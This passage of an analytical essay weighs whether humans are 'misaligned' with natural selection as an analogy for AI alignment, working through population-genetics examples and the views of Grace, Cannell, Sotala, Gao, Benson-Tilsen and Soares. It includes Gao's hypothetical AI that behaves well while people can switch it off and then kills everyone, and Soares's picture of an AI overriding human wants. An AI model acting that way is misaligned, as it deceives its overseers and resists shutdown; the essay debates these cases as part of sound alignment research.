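Another problem is that the result depends on when we start counting. Every living organism belongs to an unbroken line going back billions of years, so humans, chimpanzees and bacteria all get the same perfect score if we count from the origin of life. Masel and colleagues mention gene lineages that now include all cellular life, such as those behind the machinery cells use to make proteins. Humans get a score of their own only if we start counting when *Homo sapiens* became a separate species.

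### Grace's claim about the future

Since the record so far is unremarkable, Grace's case rests mainly on what may come next. She thinks humanity, or some important part of it, has a decent chance of lasting an extremely long time and spreading to other stars and galaxies. Her reasoning resembles Cannell's point about population growth. She finds it surprising that urges that worked in 200,000 BC have brought people in a very different world to a point where such a future seems plausible. Few things that have ever existed could spread across the universe, so she doubts that humans have come this close by accident.

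Grace doesn't claim that people are trying as hard as they can to make humanity last. A species whose members cared only about its survival would probably last longer. She also says there is a large chance that humans will ruin their prospects through existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential.

That caveat matters because even small risks add up over very long periods. At a 1% risk of extinction per century, a species lasts 10,000 years on average, which is short for a mammal species. For an even chance of lasting another million years, the average risk would have to be about one in 14,000 per century. A population of eight billion protects a species from the bad luck of individuals, but not from a disaster that kills everyone at once.

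Settling other star systems could change this calculation if a disaster in one place left the others unharmed. The branching process would then apply to settlements. If each settlement founded an average of two others before it failed, and the number founded followed a Poisson distribution, a single settlement's line would have about an 80% chance of lasting forever. But a danger that could spread between settlements, such as a war or a hostile AI system, would remove much of this protection.

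By this measure, Grace's claim that humanity is doing astonishingly well is a forecast that people will get through a dangerous period. If they do, humanity could outlast every other mammal. If they destroy themselves in the next few centuries, *Homo sapiens* will have lasted less than a third as long as a typical mammal species, and its intelligence will have caused its extinction.

### Can anything fail this test?

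Grace counts the survival of humanity as a success, and also the survival of "some important aspects of our being". One commenter on her essay agreed that selection generally favours persistence, but found it unclear what makes a later thing the same as an earlier one. Another said that building an AI successor counts for far more in evolutionary terms than fathering a thousand children, because what one creates need not share one's code.

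The answer changes the verdict on several possible futures.

| Future | Human genes | Human species | Some aspect of humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few thousand people live on for a million years without writing or cities | Survive | Survives | Survives |
| People replace DNA with another chemical | Lost | Depends on the definition | Survives |
| AI systems that share human values outlive all humans | Lost | Lost | Survives |
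| AI systems kill everyone but keep a library of human books | Lost | Lost | Survives, if books count |
| Everyone dies and only ruins remain | Lost | Lost | Survives, if ruins count |

Someone who accepts every entry in the last column would have to call the extermination of humanity a success if the killers preserved some human books. We can't use a measure that loose to judge whether humans have done well, because almost no outcome would count as failure.

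Bouchard's definition avoids part of the problem by comparing lineages over a stated length of time. Anyone who uses it to judge humans has to say which lineage they mean and how long it must survive. For example, the claim "*Homo sapiens* will still have living members in a million years" could turn out to be false, and AI successors and books wouldn't count as survivors under it.

Grace's broader version would need a similar list of the aspects of humanity that have to survive. She specifies that they should be important ones, which presumably rules out ruins. But selection, even in her wide sense, favours an old rock as much as an old idea, so it can't be used to decide which aspects are important. People would have to choose them by what they value. If humanity then preserved those things, that would show that people can protect what they care about. Soares and Yudkowsky could accept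 this and still claim that people don't care about what they were selected for.

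## The view that selection has no fixed target

Anyone who says that people don't care about what they were selected for is assuming that they were selected for a single thing. Kaj Sotala denies this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He thinks selection favours particular traits, such as a dark wing or a fondness for children, and that the favoured traits keep changing. Fitness, which we calculate by observing this process, measures how strongly selection currently favours a trait. If he is right, premise 1 of the argument from evolution is loose shorthand, whichever of the four measures we substitute for X.

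### A breeder and a hundred moths

Sotala imagines that he owns 100 peppered moths and wants paler ones. One gene has a light allele, B1, and a dark allele, B2. B1 accounts for 120 of the gene's 200 copies, a frequency of 0.60. He breeds only the moths that look light enough to him, and each of them contributes 100 sperm or eggs.

| Alleles | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
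| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 and B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1 and B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2 and B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

B1's 120 copies have left 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, while B2's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. B1's new frequency is 5,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.675. The rule for allele frequency gives the same result. The average copy has left 40 copies, so B1's relative fitness is 45 ÷ 40 = 1.125, and multiplying its old frequency by this gives 0.60 × 1.125 = 0.675.

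In this example, Sotala is breeding moths for light colour, not for fitness, and the two fitness values measure how much he favours light moths. If he came to prefer dark moths and reversed his standards for the same 100 moths, B2 would have a fitness of 42.5 and B1 a fitness of 30. Whatever a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition, so Sotala finds it odd to say that he was optimizing for fitness and that this gave lightness an advantage. He adds that the calculation would be the same if birds did the choosing.

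Biologists' definitions give him some support. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 Summary*, which accompanies one of the two textbooks he consulted, defines natural selection as any consistent difference in fitness among types. On that definition, "selection favours fitness" is almost uninformative. *Concepts of fitness and selection* goes further and argues that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

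### How the favoured trait changes

Natural selection has favored both light and dark peppered moths at different times. Most English peppered moths were once light, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened some cities with soot, dark moths became harder to see and spread. When the air cleared, dark wings became a handicap and light moths took over again. Sotala illustrates the speed of such changes with a light type that leaves three surviving offspring and a dark type that leaves four. If the two types start in equal numbers, the dark type makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

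The favoured trait can also change through frequency dependence, as with cheats who prosper only among honest partners. Sotala takes an example from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's textbook, in which some bacteria use energy to make both a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it.

| What most of the bacteria make | What spreads next | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Toxin and antidote | The toxin kills unprotected rivals |
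| Toxin and antidote | Antidote only | Every rival is immune, so the toxin is wasted energy |
| Antidote only | Neither | Nobody makes the toxin, so the antidote is wasted energy |

The last row leads back to the first, and the cycle can go on indefinitely. Selection favours making the toxin at one stage and opposes it at another, even though the climate and food supply stay the same.

Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. In another of Sotala's textbook examples, some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and leave more water and nutrients for the new trees. Suppose that a bush among bushes leaves 10 seedlings and the first tree among them leaves 12. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and spend much of their energy on trunks, so each leaves only 6. A lone bush in that forest would leave only 3. The trunk, like gene A, therefore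 keeps gaining on its rivals even as the average falls from 10 seedlings to 6.

### What Fisher's theorem covers

The trees seem to contradict the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Many people have taken the theorem to mean that selection always raises a population's average fitness, which would suggest that selection has a fixed direction, if not a fixed target.

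Fisher made a narrower claim about how much selection would change average fitness just by changing allele frequencies, if each allele's effect on fitness stayed the same. This change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the separate effects of individual alleles. Since a variance can't be negative, neither can this part of the change in average fitness.

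The breeder's moths fit the formula exactly. A moth's fitness here is its chance of breeding, which is 1 for the lightest type, 0.75 for the middle type and 0.5 for the darkest. Average fitness is 0.80 and the variance in fitness is 0.03, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.03 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0375. If the moths mate at random and the breeder's standards don't change, average fitness in the next generation is 0.8375.

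If the breeder switches to preferring dark moths just before that generation breeds, the average chance of breeding falls to 0.6625. Selection still raised the average by 0.0375, but the breeder's new preference lowered it by 0.175.

The same thing happens to the trees, except that they cause the damage themselves. If the effect of shade grows in proportion to the share of plants that are trees, then when half the plants are trees, a tree leaves 9 seedlings and a bush leaves 6.5. Over the next generation, selection adds about 0.2 to the average of 7.75 seedlings per plant, while the extra shade takes away about 0.5.

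Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's textbook, as quoted by Sotala, treats frequency dependence as a case where the theorem doesn't apply. Under George Price's 1972 reading, the theorem does apply, but only to the first of the two effects. Neither reading implies that average fitness rises overall or reaches a maximum. The textbook says selection alone should raise average fitness by a few per cent a generation, but that changing environments, harmful mutations and other factors continually offset the gain.

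### What selection favoured in people

If fitness was never the target, we can ask instead whether people still pursue the particular things that selection favoured in their ancestors. Sotala thinks they mostly do, and lists desires to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, including other people's. The desire for sex was never enough by itself to leave descendants, since children need years of care to survive. He therefore rejects the common story that sex reliably led to descendants until contraception became available.

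People also limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. In a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, who can put their children to work, have more of them than foragers, who have to carry and feed theirs for years. Sotala concludes that people evolved to weigh children against other things, which produces small families in some conditions and large ones in others. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If he is right, modern couples who stop at two children are making much the same trade-off as their ancestors did.

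Commenters on Sotala's essay found weaknesses in this account. One pointed out that forager societies did not have the below-replacement birth rates now common in rich countries. Another said that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. The same commenter noted that some sperm donors have hundreds of children with little effort, yet almost no other men take the opportunity. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. This explains the behaviour well, but it also means accepting the premise Soares needs for his claim about aims, which is that people's desires don't extend to a new and very effective way of spreading their genes.

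A third commenter asked how Sotala's view could ever make a false prediction. If selection favoured a trait and the trait spread, most people will have it. Sotala's claim avoids this problem only where the environment has changed. People with pensions, careers and contraceptives might have stopped wanting children, but most have not. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted children.

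Training an AI to care about human values seems to Sotala more like selecting people to care about their offspring than like selecting them for fitness, and care for offspring has survived an enormous growth in human abilities. When people put something else before children, they are acting on another desire that selection also favoured. If training really has one constant criterion, an AI would have no such competing desires, so it might keep to that criterion better than people have kept to theirs. However, Sotala calls the evidence from evolution weak and prefers more direct arguments about AI.

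### Old drives with new results

In the longest reply to the essay, Leo Gao (leogao) agrees that calling inclusive fitness the objective is somewhat sloppy, that what selection favours changes, and that people still have their ancestors' drives, but denies that any of this weakens the argument from evolution. In Gao's view, the argument requires only a drive that reliably led to some result in the old environment and no longer does in the new one. It doesn't require a constant criterion or a new drive.

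Gao imagines an AI that has only ever wanted to make tiny metallic squiggles. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy so that they keep it running. Once they can't, it kills everyone and makes squiggles. Anyone who had inferred its drive from its earlier behaviour would have been badly mistaken.

How far behaviour can change depends on the drive. Breathing is at one extreme, because the drive and the behaviour are nearly the same. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other, because they don't prescribe any particular action and people have to work out how to act on them. For almost all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. People eventually eradicated smallpox by mass-producing vaccines and running international organizations, which selection could not have favoured directly because nobody had done these things before. An outside observer might have thought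 that people had suddenly acquired a new drive.

Sotala accepts the weak form of the argument but not the strong one, which predicts catastrophic drift by default. He thinks the eradication of smallpox doesn't support the strong form, because ancient people who heard about it would have understood it and perhaps cheered. He also thinks that if an AI extended its drives to new situations the way people have, we would generally be happy with the result.

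I think ancient people would cheer, since they hated disease as much as we do. People threatened by the squiggle-maker share no such concern with it. Sotala's reassurance therefore holds only if training has already given the AI the drives its designers wanted. He thinks a constant criterion makes that likely, but Gao's example is a system that behaved well in training for a reason other than having those drives.

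They also disagree about birth rates. Gao treats the decline as evidence that old drives no longer produce the result they once did. Sotala gives more weight to the fact that most people still want children, and notes that births have been falling for a relatively short time.

Gao also questions whether a breeder and a flock of birds are alike. A breeder's taste determines which moths are fit, whereas selection in the wild favours whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. Soot on the trees wouldn't make the breeder want dark moths, but it reverses which colour is more likely to survive hunting by birds. Gao therefore thinks that survival and reproduction come closer to describing what selection favours than any colour does.

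This seems right to me. The sums are the same in both cases, as Sotala says, but they don't show why one colour wins. An animal that grows a thick coat in the cold and a thin one in the heat can keep its advantage when the climate changes, while an animal with a permanent thick coat would lose it. We can describe what selection favoured either as thick fur and then thin fur, or as fur that suits the weather. Only the second description covers the whole history. Gao says, however, that the argument about AI doesn't depend on this point.

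### Selected for one thing, pursuing another

Benson-Tilles accepts part of Sotala's view but still thinks humans are a warning. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he compares evolution to a program that searches for computer chip designs with short delays. The program may find extraordinarily good designs, but it doesn't rank possible futures for the rest of the world. He says evolution likewise has no utility function, so people can't have betrayed its values. He reserves the term "values-misaligned" for cases where one agent makes another that tramples on its maker's goals.

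He instead calls humans "selection-misaligned", meaning that a powerful process selected for X and produced a general, strategic planner that tries to achieve Y. That process ran along humanity's own line of descent, from the first living thing to people. He doesn't apply the term to evolution as a whole, which he thinks contributed little to the design of humans.

That restriction helps answer an objection in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), a post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled. If we count all the products of evolution, bacteria and trees make up much more of life than people do, so the apparent target depends on how much weight each organism gets. But bacteria that are not our ancestors contributed little to the design of the human brain, so their abundance doesn't show what selection favoured in human ancestors.

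Cannell replies that evolution does have a utility function, namely the direction in which it pushes populations. Programs that simulate evolution have a fitness function written into them. Real DNA also contains far more regularity than a random string of the same letters, and he attributes this to selection for fitness. Benson-Tilles agrees that evolution optimizes, but says a direction does not rank long-run futures.

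They also disagree about whether intentions matter. Cannell treats an animal that chose not to breed the same as one that died young before leaving offspring. Benson-Tilles counts the choice as evidence of what the animal is trying to do, and he is right to, because "selection-misaligned" is a claim about aims.

The term still doesn't specify what X is. Benson-Tilles takes X to be success at making one's genes more common, and he finds that people pursue other things. Sotala takes X to be a set of traits that includes care for children, and he finds that people still pursue those traits. Both agree that evolution never wanted anything, but they reach opposite conclusions about humans because they define X differently.

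Soares also agrees that evolution can't want anything, but in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* he says this doesn't make the situation any better. If evolution could tell us that it had really wanted us to stick to our genes, he argues, we wouldn't particularly care. He expects an AI to take the same attitude to us. It might notice that people would object to its plans on some interpretations of what they want, decide that their wants were too incoherent to count as clear goals, and carry on anyway. He thinks even a perfectly clear wish offers no protection against a powerful creature that doesn't care about it. This doesn't answer Sotala, who asks whether training will produce such a creature.

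### Why a measure is still necessary

If selection has no fixed target, as Sotala holds, we can't call humans a failure merely because they score low on inclusive fitness or allele frequency, or a success merely because there are eight billion of them.

But he still needs a measure to support his own claims, such as that selection favoured caring for children. Showing this requires evidence that people who cared for their children left more copies of the relevant alleles than people who didn't. Allele frequency is the natural measure here, and he uses it for his moths. Inclusive fitness would usually work too. Total population would be misleading, because a gene like A can spread while the population shrinks. Lineage survival would be too coarse, since a line can last for a million years while selection favours first one trait and then its opposite.

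Suppose that nearly every baby our ancestors looked after was a close relative. Selection for looking after one's own children, for looking after any baby within reach and for helping one's genes to spread would then have favoured almost the same behaviour. We could learn from a perfect record of allele frequencies how strongly selection favoured that behaviour, but not which of the three descriptions to treat as the target of selection. The choice affects how we judge alignment, because a couple who adopt a baby and have no other children fit the second description perfectly and the third hardly at all.

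## Must the measure be one that selection acted on?

Among our ancestors, selection could have favoured both caring for one's own children and spreading one's genes. The size of the human species is a more doubtful measure, because it may never have affected which genes lasted. Benson-Tilsen rejects it for this reason in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where he argues that we should judge human minds by the criterion by which selection shaped them.

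He takes this principle from AI development. He cares more about the criteria developers "are concretely using day-to-day" to decide which changes to keep than about what they ultimately want. For example, a company might want a truthful assistant but keep whichever version users rate most highly. Its wish for truth would then affect the assistant only to the extent that users gave truthful versions higher ratings.

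Poultry breeding shows how much the selection criterion can matter. A farmer who wants more eggs can breed from the hens that lay the most, but some of those hens may do well by bullying their cage-mates. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead kept families of hens together and bred from the families that performed best as a group. Annual deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations, largely because the hens attacked one another less. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues from examples in animal husbandry, team sports and professional organizations that selection among groups spreads behaviour that helps the group, whether or not anyone understands why.

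### Naming the goal afterwards

In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Benson-Tilsen accused Cannell of choosing the goal after seeing the result. If someone could run a huge search, pick out the most extreme thing it produced and declare that this had been the goal, no search could be misaligned with its product.

The charge is a little too strong, because Cannell does count extinction as a failure. But every living species has avoided extinction, so we learn little from this about what any of them was selected for.

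Another commenter defended Cannell by pointing out that humans are not the first species to multiply. Some species have always left more descendant species than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did. Selection among species is therefore old, and nobody invented it to make humans look good. The commenter granted that more selection happens within species.

Benson-Tilsen's principle can rule out some measures, but it may leave more than one, because several criteria can fit the same history of selection. One commenter observed that evolution so far looks equally like a search for genes that leave many copies in DNA and a search for genes that leave many copies in any medium that works like DNA. These criteria would give different results only if something new happened, such as people moving their minds into computers.

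### General Evolution and Lineage Evolution

Benson-Tilsen thinks that he and Cannell are partly talking about different processes. In one, which he calls General Evolution, any patterns that make themselves more common come to dominate the world, including genes, organisms and catchy ideas. These patterns can also combine, as genes do in an organism. If General Evolution had a goal, it would roughly be for there to be things that make many copies of themselves. Eight billion humans would be a fine result by that standard.

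Lineage Evolution is the selection that took place along one species' ancestry, from the first life form through all its ancestor species to the species itself. Benson-Tilsen says that at every step, human Lineage Evolution promoted genes that made organisms good at spreading those genes. He attributes the vast majority of the design work in humans to this process, so he judges humans by its criterion.

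The distinction doesn't settle which measure to use, though, because species survival was one of the filters in Lineage Evolution too. The human line passed through a long series of species, each of which had to survive long enough to give rise to another. We still need to know how much of the human mind species survival explains, compared with selection among members of the same species.

### Selection at many levels

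In reply to the example of genes A and B, Cannell says that selection works on genes, individuals, local groups and species at the same time. A gene may spread inside a local population at that population's expense, but he expects selection at larger scales to counteract it. A species is spread over many places, and limited interbreeding between its local populations slows the spread of such genes. He concludes that the success of a species is a legitimate score.

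He compares species to corporations. Most innovation in a large corporation may come from competition among its own staff, but the corporation still largely optimizes for profit. The comparison works less well for the traits of the staff than for the corporation's earnings. If managers win promotion by outshining their colleagues, a profitable corporation can fill up with people who are mainly good at that.

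Philosophers of biology have separated the questions that people mix up here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes four questions behind debates about "the" unit of selection. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes them as the questions of which entity interacts with the environment, which passes on heritable structure, which has the adaptations, and which benefits. The answers can differ within a single case. Cannell's score shows that the human species benefited, while Benson-Tilsen asks what kind of success the human brain is an adaptation for.

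### Splitting selection into two parts

Biologists can use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to measure how much selection happens at each level. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, explains that it expresses the effect of selection on a trait as a covariance, a measure of how strongly the trait and reproductive success vary together. In a population made up of groups, that effect divides into selection between groups and selection within them.

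In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100, altruists help everyone in their group, which reduces their own number of offspring, and offspring behave as their parents did. Altruists leave 1.8 offspring each in the first group and 1.0 in the second, while selfish members leave 2.0 and 1.2.

| Group | Altruists at the start | Altruists' offspring | Selfish members' offspring | Altruists' share afterwards |
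| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80 of 100 | 144 | 40 | 78.3% |
| Second | 20 of 100 | 20 | 96 | 17.2% |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 164 | 136 | 54.7% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises from 50% to 54.7% in the whole population. It rises because the first group, where most altruists live, leaves 184 offspring, while the second leaves only 116.

Let W be a group's average number of offspring, P its share of altruists, ΔP the change in that share, and w̄ the average number of offspring in the whole population. For groups of equal size,

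change in altruists' share = [cov(W, P) + average of (W × ΔP)] ÷ w̄

The first group's W is 1.84, which is 0.34 above the average of 1.5, and its P is 0.3 above average. The second group is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.102, and dividing by 1.5 gives a gain of 6.8 percentage points between groups. W × ΔP is −0.032 in each group, and dividing by 1.5 gives a loss of 2.1 points within groups. The net gain is 4.7 points. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection as the between-group part.

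### What altruism needs in order to spread

The groups have to differ in how many altruists they start with. If both had started with 50, altruists would have left 1.4 offspring each and selfish members 1.6, assuming the benefit of living with altruists rises in proportion to their number. The altruists' share of the population would then have fallen to 46.7%.

More altruistic groups also have to grow faster or last longer than others. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* builds this in by assuming that groups with higher average payoffs grow relative to the rest.

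The differences between groups have to last, too. If our two groups stayed separate and kept growing under the same rules, altruists would peak at about 65% of the population after five generations, then decline towards zero because selfish members would take over the first group. Altruism can persist only if new groups keep forming in which altruists live mostly with other altruists. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism* reports that, in a computer model of colonies, selection within colonies tended to work against altruists, so selection among colonies would have to offset this.

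These conditions are demanding. Martins and Nomura recount that critics in the 1960s concluded group selection works only if groups are small, have little migration and high relatedness, and die out or reproduce at different rates. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, similar individuals living together help group selection by increasing the differences between groups and leaving less variation for selection to act on within each group.

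Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for the example. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruists, and the average selfish member lives in one that is 32% altruists. The difference, 0.36, serves as the relatedness term. Each altruist gives up 0.2 offspring and adds about 1.33 to its group. Multiplying 1.33 by 0.36 gives 0.48, which is more than the 0.2 given up. *Price's equation made clear* argues that kin selection and group selection are different ways of thinking about the same process, and that decades of argument between their supporters were "largely over nothing".

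Martins and Nomura are more cautious, because two accounts can match mathematically but describe different causes. Suppose the 80 and 20 instead carry an allele that makes them healthier, so that each leaves two offspring while everyone else leaves one. Nobody affects anyone else's reproduction, but the first group still grows faster, and the between-group part of the equation is 6 points, nearly as much as in the example with altruists. To show that group selection caused a change, biologists therefore need evidence about how group members affect one another.

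Gardner proves that the change in groups' average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in group fitness only if there is no selection within groups. The Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of genetically near-identical parts, meets this condition. Most animal groups don't, and a human population certainly doesn't, because its members differ genetically and leave different numbers of children. The result therefore counts against treating the species as the thing selection improves.

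### The sex ratio as a gauge

The sex ratio lets us compare the two levels in nature. Extra daughters would usually help a population grow, but selection on individuals and genes favours equal investment in the two sexes, as Fisher argued in 1930. Most species have near-equal sex ratios, which suggests that selection within populations is usually stronger than selection between them.

Hamilton's exceptions make this better evidence, since they show that the ratio does shift when groups matter. In some parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place. Their offspring mate there, and only the daughters fly off to start new groups. A group with more daughters sends out more founders, and a mother who has many sons mostly makes them compete with one another. In 1967, Hamilton calculated that if n mothers share a site, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to

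(n − 1) ÷ 2n

That is 25% for two mothers, 40% for five and 49% for fifty. A mother on her own should have just enough sons to mate with her daughters. Real wasps broadly follow this pattern.

Human mothers have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so the sex ratio shows no sign of selection for faster population growth. But in mammals, the father's sperm determine the sex of the offspring, and about half of them carry a Y chromosome, so selection may have had little variation to act on. Human fathers also often help feed their children, so a mostly female population might not have grown much faster. Selection between groups could still have been strong enough to affect other traits, such as how willingly people share food.

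### How slowly species turn over

Selection among species has far fewer opportunities to act than selection among individuals. A table in *Selection* (Encyclopedia of Life Sciences, 2001) rates the turnover of genes and individuals as high and that of species as very low. The human and chimpanzee lineages split six or seven million years, or roughly 250,000 generations, ago. Palaeontologists have named only about twenty species on the human side of that split. Selection therefore had at most a few dozen species to act on in the whole period, compared with thousands of individuals in every generation.

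Rice (1995), in *A Genetical Theory of Species Selection*, worked out when species selection could overcome opposing selection on individuals. In his model, one allele helps species survive or split into new species, while a rival allele helps the individuals that carry it. Each new species starts as a small sample from a parent species. The allele that helps species can last only if parent species produce daughter species before mutation and individual selection replace it with the rival.

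The table below applies his equation to a rival that arises by mutation in one copy per million each generation and gives individuals with two copies a 1% advantage. Each daughter species has ten founders.

| Generations before the species splits | Rival allele's share | Chance that a daughter species starts without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 56% |
| 1,500 | 27% | 0.2% |

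For humans, 1,500 generations is less than 40,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 12,000 generations, so selection among individuals has had plenty of time to replace such an allele. Rice notes that fossils make new species seem rarer than they are, because many isolated populations leave no trace or look too similar to tell apart. Even so, he found only a few lineages that split often enough for species selection to overcome individual selection at mutation rates of about one in a million. Traits like body size generally change too easily for species selection to affect them.

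There is still a good case that species selection happens. The palaeontologist David Jablonski found that among fossil molluscs, widespread species tended to last longer, and closely related species had ranges of similar size. A range belongs to the species as a whole, so range size looks like a heritable species trait that affects survival. Species selection may also help explain why sexual reproduction is so common, since lineages that give it up seem to die out sooner.

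But the measure used in species selection differs from Cannell's. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes selection in which groups affect how well their members reproduce from selection in which the groups themselves multiply or die out. Species selection is the second kind. A species does well by lasting and leaving daughter species. A large population, such as the eight billion members of *Homo sapiens*, helps only if it makes those outcomes more likely, and *Homo sapiens* has no known daughter species.

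Rice suggests that selection among individuals may be mainly responsible for building complex adaptations, while selection among species determines which of those adaptations persist. The human brain would fit this account well, because species selection could have removed apes whose brains were a fatal burden without shaping the survivors' desires.

### Cultural group selection

Culture gives Cannell's side its best case, because human groups can differ far more in their customs than in their genes. Marriage and migration mix genes between neighbouring groups, but newcomers often adopt local customs and people who break them risk punishment, so each group's customs can stay fairly uniform and different from its neighbours'. A group with better ways of sharing food, settling quarrels or fighting wars may conquer other groups, attract their members or persuade them to copy its practices. Researchers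 call this cultural group selection.

In the earlier example, the figure of 0.36 that we used in Hamilton's rule was also the share of the variation that lay between the two groups. If the share between neighbouring human groups is 0.5% for genes and 8% for customs, a costly genetic trait would spread only if it benefited the group by more than 200 times its cost to the individual, while a costly custom would need a benefit of more than 12.5 times its cost.

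Customs could also have changed people's genes. Where groups punish thieves and cowards, people who readily feel shame or loyalty may leave more children than those who don't. Competition between groups could have helped produce motives that are now partly inborn. If so, we would have to include the success of one's group in X under Benson-Tilsen's principle. People would then look better aligned than they do on a purely genetic measure, since many are loyal to their groups and some die for them.

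Cultural group selection does not support total population as the measure, because it usually happens between groups of people, not between humans and other species. If one tribe wipes out another and takes its land, the custom that helped it win becomes more common, but the number of humans may stay the same or fall. Loyalty to one's own tribe could spread this way even if constant warfare kept the human population small.

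### Evidence that species numbers shaped human motives

Human population growth can't be that evidence, because most of it happened in the last 10,000 years, long after selection had built brains much like ours. Benson-Tilsen adds that growth can be a side effect of pursuing something else. Technology gives people power they can use for almost any purpose, and one temporary result is more copies of human DNA. He would rather look at what people do once they no longer need to pursue power or resources as a means to other ends.

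Genetic evidence would be more convincing. Researchers could look for variants that affect how much people care about others, or how many children they want, and use ancient DNA to track them through time. If such variants kept becoming rarer within populations but became more common overall because the populations that had them grew faster, the Price equation would have a negative within-group term and a larger positive between-group term. The researchers would also have to show that carriers had helped their neighbours reproduce, unlike the healthy people in the example above. Even this would only establish that population growth mattered in competition among humans. To show that the size of the whole species mattered, they would need the same pattern across many related species, and most human relatives left no readable DNA.

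People's choices provide a simpler test. If selection had shaped human motives mainly to increase the number of humans, a woman should willingly give up having one child if that let two strangers on another continent have one more each. Many people give money to save the lives of strangers' children, but hardly anyone has fewer children so that strangers can have more.

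## A high score, a small shortfall, or a safe future

Even if Cannell and Benson-Tilsen agreed to score humans by the number of copies of their genes, they would still disagree about whether humans are aligned with natural selection. Cannell asks whether the score is high, while Benson-Tilsen asks how far it falls below what people could have reached. Several commenters on their exchanges care more about whether the score will stay high as people become more powerful. A population can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

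### Cannell's test

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell first considers comparing natural selection and the brain directly, by treating each as a ranking of possible states of the world and checking how closely the rankings agree. He thinks this is impossible in practice, because what brains pursue is complicated and varies from person to person. Even if we could measure the agreement, we would still have to decide how much is enough.

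He therefore looks at the consequences. His argument has four steps:

1. Over the last 10,000 years or so, human brains largely determined how the world changed.
2. They pursued stand-ins for fitness, not fitness itself.
3. The resulting world scores enormously high on human fitness.
4. So any difference between what brains pursue and fitness did little damage.

The fourth step depends on how high the score could have been. Suppose the score is eight billion. If human brains could have achieved at most ten billion, pursuing stand-ins reduced the possible total by a fifth. If they could have achieved 800 billion, it reduced the total by 99%. The third step is true in both cases. A high score shows that pursuing stand-ins didn't reduce the score to zero, but it puts no upper limit on the loss.

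Cannell can accept this because he counts only extinction, or something close to it, as failure. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he says that even a future with a few million people, living in biological bodies or detailed simulations, would be a partial success. One commenter guessed that humanity would reach about 1% of the highest possible score, even if people aligned very powerful AI, and called that a failure on evolution's part. Cannell replied that people don't normally use the word that way. If the largest possible fortune is $100 trillion, someone with $100 billion has only 0.1% of it, but nobody would call that person a failure at being rich.

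His low bar suits the prediction he is answering, which is that AI will kill everyone, not that it will hold humanity to 1% of its potential. If human brains had driven the species to extinction, that would have been a close precedent for what the people he criticizes fear. But someone can accept that this hasn't happened and still think people don't care about fitness.

### Benson-Tilsen's test

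Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person who left few descendants would obviously have left more by trying. He admits this is often hard to answer with confidence, but says that for many humans the answer is "yes, obviously".

Two imaginary islands illustrate the difference between the tests. Each had 1,000 people when its inhabitants began farming.

| | Northern island | Southern island |
| --- | --- | --- |
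| Population now | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| Children each woman raises | 2 | 1.6 |
| Children each woman could raise | 6 | 1.6 |
| Cannell's test | Passes easily | Has not failed yet |
| Benson-Tilsen's test | Fails | Passes |

The northern islanders are a thousand times as numerous as their ancestors, but they raise only a third of the children they could. The southern islanders have poor soil and a lot of disease, and although they raise every child they can, their numbers are still falling.

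Cannell and Benson-Tilsen disagree in the same way about individuals. Cannell says that Elon Musk is on track for a very high genetic score without consciously aiming at one. Benson-Tilsen accepts that men like Musk, and kings who had many children, are evidence that something in people tracks how many offspring they have. But he asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he really tried. He thinks very few people would pass his test, with candidates including the most dedicated sperm donors, women who freely choose to have a dozen children, and Genghis Khan.

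A difficulty with this test is that what one person could achieve depends on what everyone else does. A woman on the northern island could raise six children partly because her neighbours raise two and leave plenty of food. If every woman raised six, the population would triple each generation. At that rate, the world's 8.3 billion people would become two trillion in five generations, but food would run out long before then.

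Relative fitness makes the limit stricter, because people can't all raise theirs at once. If every man volunteered as a sperm donor, the average man would have no more children unless women also chose to have more. Benson-Tilsen's test is therefore better evidence of what individuals are trying to do than of how well a species could have done.

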